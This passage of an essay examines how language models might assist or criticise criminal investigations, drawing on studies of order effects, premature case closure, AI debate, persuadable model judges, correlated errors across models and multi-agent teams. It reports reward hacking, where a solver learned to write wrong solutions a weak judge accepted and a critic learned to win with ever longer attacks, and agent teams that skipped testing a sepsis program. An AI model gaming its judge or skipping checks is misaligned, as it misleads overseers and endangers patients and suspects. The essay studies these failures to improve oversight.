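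By comparison, the position of the evidence had a small effect. Among the models that Igoe and colleagues trained, the largest advantage for early evidence was equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.26. Reasoning before answering reduced this advantage. Training that rewarded accurate probabilities nearly eliminated overreaction in one version of the Qwen model.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) argues that standard language models cannot avoid order effects. They process each word using only the words before it, so early evidence affects how they represent everything that follows. Removing the effect exactly would require a calculation over every possible order, and ten documents can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. In experiments with 464 people, the position of an anchor had a moderate effect, as the same theory had predicted. Even if the effect is unavoidable, it may be tiny, and for most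 of Xiao and Yu's models it was too small to detect once the models had all the evidence.

### Closing a case too early

In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) tested whether models can identify when evidence is insufficient. They made case files from official reports on aircraft, rail, shipping and chemical accidents and on vehicle defects, leaving out the conclusions. The model was given a few items of evidence and a list of neutral titles, and could request more items over up to fifteen rounds. It then had to either close the case with a cause or leave it open and name the missing evidence.

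In one case, a small plane failed to climb and hit trees. A test after the accident found low compression in an engine cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official investigators left the reason for the loss of power undetermined. A small Qwen model concluded that the engine had failed and closed the case. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash also closed the case, but wrote that the reason for the low compression could not be determined.

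Gemini named the right cause in 84 per cent of 64 test cases. It also reached a conclusion in 17 of the 41 cases that the official investigators had left undetermined. The model that graded the answers marked 91 per cent of them for stating as fact something that the evidence only suggested. A second grading model marked 55 per cent, so the exact rate is uncertain.

Bi and colleagues took 23 cases that should be closed and deleted the evidence on which the conclusion rested. As a control, they deleted the same number of other items. Gemini closed every control case and still closed 93 per cent of the cases without the decisive evidence. The small Qwen model closed 93 per cent of the control cases and 87 per cent of those without the decisive evidence.

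In tests by Bi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the most recent model in any of these experiments, usually held back when the decisive evidence had been deleted. It closed 35 per cent of those cases, compared with 83 per cent of the control cases. This result counts against their conclusion that more capable models aren't necessarily better at knowing when to stop. However, GPT-6 Sol had an advantage, because the deleted items were the ones it had cited itself when it produced examples for training other models.

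Training on such examples made the small Qwen model more cautious. Its closure rate fell from 52 per cent in the control cases to 26 per cent when the decisive evidence was missing, and the share of its answers that overstated the evidence fell from 97 to 35 per cent. It barely improved at finding causes, and it left open more than half of the cases it should have closed. Further training that rewarded only correct decisions about whether to close a case made the model more accurate overall, but its decisions then depended less on the evidence. When the reward also included a grade for the quality of the conclusion, the model almost stopped closing cases.

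A model can learn when to name a cause and when to call a case undetermined without using the evidence. Most American aviation and vehicle-defect cases ended undetermined, while most of the others ended with a cause. A rule that used only a case's source scored 83 per cent, about as well as the best models. A police model might similarly learn that certain kinds of case usually end in a conviction.

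### Models and people on the same cases

*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) compared models with people on eleven cases from a detective board game. Players read an introduction, then visited about fifteen places per case in any order. After each visit, they answered questions such as how the victim died. Scores ranged from 0 to 3 and rewarded correct answers, especially early ones. Five computer science students averaged 1.43, and the best of them scored 1.80. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.10 and its o3-pro scored 2.14.

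Five students are too few to represent people in general, let alone detectives. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and successive releases had improved quickly. The order in which the two main models visited places resembled the students' only moderately (correlations of about 0.5), but the students resembled each other no more closely (0.44). Their advantage shrank in longer cases, although the longest was only about 4,000 words, a fraction of a real criminal file.

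The game doesn't measure bias directly, since a player can keep a wrong theory for a while and still finish with a good score. This version also makes every player visit every place, so no player can fail to collect evidence, as Burgaud did when he refused the defence's requests for further inquiries.

### What a model can do that a judge cannot

A language model can reread a case file as if for the first time, which a judge who has spent a year on the case can't do. The experiments give some idea of how much a fresh reading would help.

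In Xiao and Yu's archives, order effects almost vanished when models received everything at once, although this can't help with evidence that nobody collected. Bi and colleagues also tried it on their twenty largest files, using a version of the small Qwen model they had trained. Given the whole file, the model closed 61 per cent of the cases it should have closed, compared with 93 per cent when it fetched its own evidence, but it identified the main cause more often.

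The experiment with dead ends supports restarting a model without its first theory, because models switched to a better route more often when they had no record of the failed one. Leelawat and Griffin also hid a model's earlier answers from it at every step, but they didn't test the same model with those answers visible. At Outreau, the new judge, Cyril Lacombe, inherited Burgaud's reasoning along with the file. To avoid the same problem, a restarted model would need the evidence without the notes from the first attempt.

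Researchers have reordered evidence to measure order effects, and the same method could be used to check a model's conclusion about a real case file. A sample of random orders would be enough. If twenty orders produced three different suspects, the conclusion would not be safe. If all twenty produced the same suspect, the order would probably not be the reason, though the model could still be wrong.

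An investigator could test a case by deleting evidence, as Bi and colleagues did to test their models. For example, the investigator could have a model assess the Outreau file without Myriam Badaoui's statements to see how much of the case against each suspect remained. The result would be useful only if the model's conclusions followed the evidence, and Gemini's conclusions mostly did not follow it.

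Before making an inquiry, a model can also estimate how much each possible result would change its conclusion. Igoe and colleagues used their trained models to choose biology experiments this way. The first experiment chosen was about 2.5 times as informative as the one the best commercial model picked when simply asked. Their trained model did no better than the others when simply asked to choose, so the gain came from the calculation. For the Winnipeg police, such a calculation would probably have favoured the 100-dollar test of the twine.

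One disadvantage is that the same model may work on thousands of cases and repeat the same mistake across them. Suppose 200 files each contain the same kind of misleading laboratory report. If 200 detectives take one file each, and each has a one-in-five chance of misreading the report, about 40 will get it wrong, and their colleagues' different readings may expose the error. If one model handles all 200 files and there is a one-in-five chance that it misreads every report, the average number of errors is still 40, but the actual number is either 0 or 200, and there are no conflicting readings to expose the error.

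There are signs that models' errors would cluster in this way. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, from the same developer, failed at the same stage of the search and to almost the same degree. Calder and colleagues warn that a model could make several officers' statements about an incident nearly identical, which a defence lawyer could present as collusion. This similarity would also make it harder to tell independent accounts from copied ones, as happened with the children's accounts at Outreau.

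Once found, a shared error is easier to correct because police could run the corrected model on every affected file. To do so, they would need to have kept the original, unsummarised evidence, along with the instructions and drafts. Calder and colleagues found no agreement yet on how to treat such drafts, and the Hertfordshire trial showed that disclosing every version adds work for police and prosecutors.

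## Whether an AI system can supply its own opposition

A language model can criticise an investigation cheaply and at any hour. How useful the criticism is depends largely on how much the critic has in common with the investigator. A police force could ask one model for several estimates, have it argue both sides, have copies of it debate, or have different models review each other's work. The most independent critic would be an outside party with its own model and its own access to evidence.

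### One model arguing with itself

People can sometimes improve a guess by guessing again later and averaging the two, because the errors partly cancel. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether language models benefit from a similar method. In one item, GPT-6.1 Sol read about Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and estimated the probability that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave 2 per cent when asked for one number. When asked for five estimates with a weight for each, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 per cent, for a weighted average of 1.9.

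The five estimates are hardly separate opinions, because the model writes them all in one reply and each number depends on the ones before it. In a later test, asking for weights as well as estimates raised three measures of error by two to four percentage points. The request itself caused the harm, since the errors differed by less than a tenth of a point whether the average used the weights or ignored them. An AI investigator that lists five probabilities of guilt may therefore not have considered five possibilities.

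Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, make one model take both sides by changing its internal calculations. They give it pairs of questions, such as what evidence supports the view that the food additive MSG is harmful and what evidence challenges it. They average the difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of question to get a direction associated with taking a side. Adding or subtracting this direction at various strengths produces several versions of the model, some more inclined to affirm a claim and others more inclined to dispute it. The method blends their answers using weights that depend on the question.

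Kim and Torr report that this made answers less dependent on how a question was worded, and that it matched or beat debates between copies of a model while using much less computation. That would help an investigator whose instructions already hint at a culprit. But all the versions have the same training and use the same file, so none of them can identify an alibi that nobody recorded.

### Copies of a model in debate

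In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Its proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an opponent is looking for flaws. Fuller wanted opposing lawyers mainly to keep the judge's mind open, but AI debate is also supposed to bring out facts.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known early success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story but saw quotations that a program had checked against the text. Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both human and model judges. A single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, helped much less. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive,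 but less accurate when the lone adviser was.

Much of this gain may have come from the quotations, since the judges otherwise had no access to the story. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and others tried debate on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. In these tests, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone, according to a summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). A reviewing judge with eight volumes to read in 48 hours, as at Douai, is between these two situations, because he has access to the evidence but can't read most of it.

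Later work has narrowed down when debate helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming or logic problem and a second copy of that model criticise the solution or agree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The critic improved the judge's score by between 7 and 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two. The improvement came mainly from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions.

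In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did far less checking once it had a critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the importance of the judge's checking fits what Brown and colleagues found about judging models that deferred to a reviewer's false note. Further rounds of rebuttal after a single critique added no measurable benefit.

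Carro and colleagues studied judges who already had an opinion, which is closer to the problem of tunnel vision. They chose ten little-known scientific topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. The judges picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. The table shows their results beside those of Khan and colleagues, who compared judges with and without a debate.

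| Judges | Correct without or before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Models (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 76% |
| People (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 88% |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 (Carro and colleagues) | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | 85% | 79% |

Debate raised the accuracy of Carro and colleagues' human judges from somewhat below the 50 per cent expected by chance to somewhat above it. A lone adviser did not improve their accuracy. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be random variation, but most of the other model judges also gained little or nothing.

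Adding more model judges did not help. In panels of similar models, minority judges that were right switched to the majority's verdict more often than minority judges that were wrong, even though the correct ones had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. If a police force used five copies of one model as a review panel, the only copy that had detected a mistake might therefore switch to the majority's wrong verdict.

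The debaters in these experiments argued for a side because they were instructed to. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, gave the critic something closer to a stake in the outcome. They trained one model as both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic of the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. The solver's reward was its share of the judge's votes, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

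Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was slightly higher, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6. But a critic rewarded for winning, like a partisan lawyer, needs rules and a judge who is hard to fool. In early trials the critic learned to write ever longer attacks and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit its attacks to 150 words or fewer.

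### Judges that a good advocate can sway

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how easily language models acting as judges are swayed. They used fifteen appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each case, and twenty judges (different models, or the same model with more or less reasoning) decided who should win. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each would have won about half the time before a judge that ignored advocacy.

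Stronger advocates won between 58 and about 70 per cent of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time. Better arguments ought to win more often, and these cases have no agreed answer, so the figures don't show that the judges were wrong. But giving the advocates the arguments that lawyers had used in the real cases narrowed the gap only slightly, so the stronger advocates' advantage probably lay partly in presentation.

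The effect of order is harder to defend. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 per cent of trials for the steadiest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 58 per cent for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning. The GPT-5 nano judge had seemed the least persuadable, apparently because it could not tell good arguments from bad ones, so a low persuadability score can reflect that inability as well as firmness.

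Suttle and Lillis also had each judge decide a case alone and then showed it an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11 per cent of trials when it received the argument as part of a new question, but in 55 per cent when the conversation also contained its own earlier decision. GPT-5.1 showed no such increase. So for some models, a critic could overturn a sound conclusion simply by objecting to it. Having a fresh copy of the judge read the arguments in both orders would reduce both problems.

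### Different models with the same blind spot

Suppose five reviewers each miss an error in 30 per cent of cases. If they fail independently, all five miss it in only 0.24 per cent of cases (0.3 to the fifth power). If a blind spot they all share accounts for 20 of those 30 percentage points, all five miss the error in about 20 per cent of cases, more than eighty times as often, and a hundred such reviewers would do no better. Adding one outsider who also misses 30 per cent of errors but doesn't share the blind spot would reduce the figure to about 6 per cent.

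Real models have correlated errors of this kind. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. Each model was wrong on 28 to 36 per cent of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item, but they were all wrong on 51.

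A panel of n judges is worth roughly n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes, where r is the average correlation between their errors. For nine models with a correlation of 0.39, this gives about 2.2 votes. The same measure gave between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators across Kohli's three sets of items, so people's errors are also correlated, but less strongly. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, so their agreement was still evidence, though much weaker than agreement among nine independent judges would be.

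A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer and outvoted those that were right.

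Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2 per cent. Neither voting nor choosing the best model for each question can recover an answer that no model gave. Chen's estimate of this share from the correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3 per cent, so testing reviewers in pairs can understate how often a whole panel fails. However, the 5.2 per cent is only 17 problems, and a wrong answer key would look the same as a shared mistake.

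Buying the second model from another developer seems likely to reduce shared mistakes but not to eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more often when both are wrong if they come from the same company, and that more accurate models also agree more on their mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves.

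Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much it helps to use a second model from a different developer. They read fifteen models' verdicts on true and false claims from the models' internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors fell from 0.36 within a family to 0.26 across families. The share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, from 9.8 per cent within a family to 8.9 per cent across families. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share was slightly higher across families.

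The arithmetic explains why. If two reviewers accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have correlation r, both accept a false claim with probability

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

If two reviewers each accept 30 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, 9 per cent of false claims would get past both. A correlation of 0.26 between their errors raises this to 14.5 per cent, and a correlation of 0.36 raises it to 16.6 per cent. If each reviewer's error rate fell to 20 per cent, the figure would be 9.8 per cent even at the higher correlation. A more accurate second reviewer may therefore help more than one from a different company.

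Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The tester asks two models whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they have made the same mistake. An investigator could ask two models whether a suspect reached a house before a witness did and, separately, whether he arrived after her. The test misses consistent mistakes, such as when the suspect arrived after the witness but both models say he arrived before her and deny that he arrived after.

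A blind spot can also come from the case file, as it did with the fibres in the Morin case and the twine in the Sophonow case. Five unrelated models would have made the same mistakes if they had read only the material the lawyers had. An outside reviewer therefore needs to use a different model and have access to the exhibits and witnesses. None of these experiments tested such a reviewer.

### Teams in which nobody takes charge

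Reviewers can also fail because each leaves the problem to someone else, as the French judges did at Outreau. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this with teams of up to twelve Claude agents. In one task, a manager and eight programmers wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep costs below a limit that made this impossible, so they had to choose what to sacrifice.

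How safely a model works alone is a poor guide to how safely it works in a team. When Claude Mythos Preview agents wrote a program to detect sepsis, the share of cases it caught was, on average, 59 percentage points lower if a team wrote it than if a single agent did. When the task was to write a news recommender that avoided misinformation, the team did only 3 points worse than the single agent.

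The agents in the sepsis teams mostly did their assigned work, but they were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on patient data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents. The link was much weaker for the news recommender. The model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to the outcome of each run, so hindsight may have influenced some of the labels.

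Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for dangers in the whole system, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, let it change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. In a separate test, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote more ethical consulting proposals than a single agent did once the teams had an ethics lead outside the chain of delegation with authority over the others.

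An investigation divided among agents could fail in the same way. One agent might check the timeline, another the witness summaries and a third the laboratory reports, without any of them testing whether the suspect is innocent. The remedy would be to assign that question to one agent and let it reopen any part of the file. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their tasks involved a conflict between goals rather than a search for the truth, so investigators would have to test the remedy themselves.

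### An investigator that cannot confirm its own finding

Another approach limits what the investigating agent may decide. *MLIP Detective* (Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for faults in programs materials scientists use to predict how atoms behave. Its lead agent forms a theory about where a program goes wrong and must write down which failures it expects before any test begins. Other agents then run the tests on the suspect program and on several separately trained ones. The lead agent can reject the theory or pass it to a human expert, but under its instructions it "can never CONFIRM a failure".

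The expert can order quantum-mechanical calculations that require too much computation to use during the search. In one case, an early version of the system flagged a possible error in a program's prediction for carbon monoxide leaving a copper surface. The program predicted an energy barrier of 0.208 electronvolts, and the independent calculation gave 0.022. In another case, the agent traced a fault to inconsistent training data, and the expert accepted this without a new calculation because earlier research had already described the problem.

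An agent that writes down its predictions beforehand cannot decide afterwards that whatever it found was what it had been looking for. If Burgaud had been required to state before the Outreau searches what evidence a network that filmed children would leave, the lack of cameras and tapes would have counted against his theory. The separate decision also matters because the expert's calculation does not depend on the agent's reasoning.

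The design guards against false accusations better than against missed leads. The agent can still reject a theory on its own, and in a criminal case that theory might be the one about another suspect. The system stores its rejected theories, so a reviewer could check a sample of them, as a police version would need someone to do.

### What an internal critic could be given

Internal opposition has some advantages over lawyers and reviewing judges. A model can criticise every file, including the routine ones that Dutch reviewers had no time for, and it doesn't get tired or hungry. Unlike defence lawyers, it can also be tested repeatedly. A police force could plant known errors in a thousand old files, count how many the model finds, change the model and repeat the test. For a suspect who would otherwise have no effective opposition, even a model that misses 30 per cent of errors is a great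 improvement.

An outside opponent wants the case to fail, can look for evidence the investigator doesn't want to find, and can appeal to someone else if the investigator refuses a request. An internal critic could have the same motive and abilities to some degree.

Training can give an AI critic an incentive to win, as it did in the work of Kenton and colleagues. Whether that incentive is as good as a personal stake in the outcome depends on who sets the reward. A suspect's interest in his freedom doesn't depend on the police, but a police force that wants to close cases could make a troublesome critic less forceful or replace it. Publishing the results of tests with planted errors, or having another body train the critic, would make this harder.

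The power to demand evidence is easier to provide. It requires search tools, a budget, and a rule that the case cannot close until someone has carried out the critic's request or given reasons for refusing it. Such a critic could have insisted on the 100-dollar test of the twine. This power would go further than the French defence's right to ask for evidence, provided the investigating model doesn't rule on the requests. It would be sensible to limit the number of requests, since a critic rewarded for causing doubt would have reason to ask for every available test.

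An appeal is the hardest form of opposition for an AI system to supply internally. The software can send a disagreement to a second model, but if that model shares the investigator's training and reads its notes, it resembles the judges at Douai who looked up the passages a colleague had cited. A useful appeal has to reach someone who can overrule the operator, has time to examine the evidence, and does so before reading the first conclusion. A law or a contract is needed to oblige an outsider to hear the appeal, because software can only guarantee that it is sent.

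An accused person also knows things that are not in any file. Sophonow knew he had spent the evening delivering Christmas stockings, and the bailiff at Outreau knew what his work diaries would show. An internal critic can request a search in case the suspect has an alibi, but it has no access to his memory of where he was. To use what he remembers, the system would have to let him or his lawyer see the case while it is still open and put their own questions to the critic.
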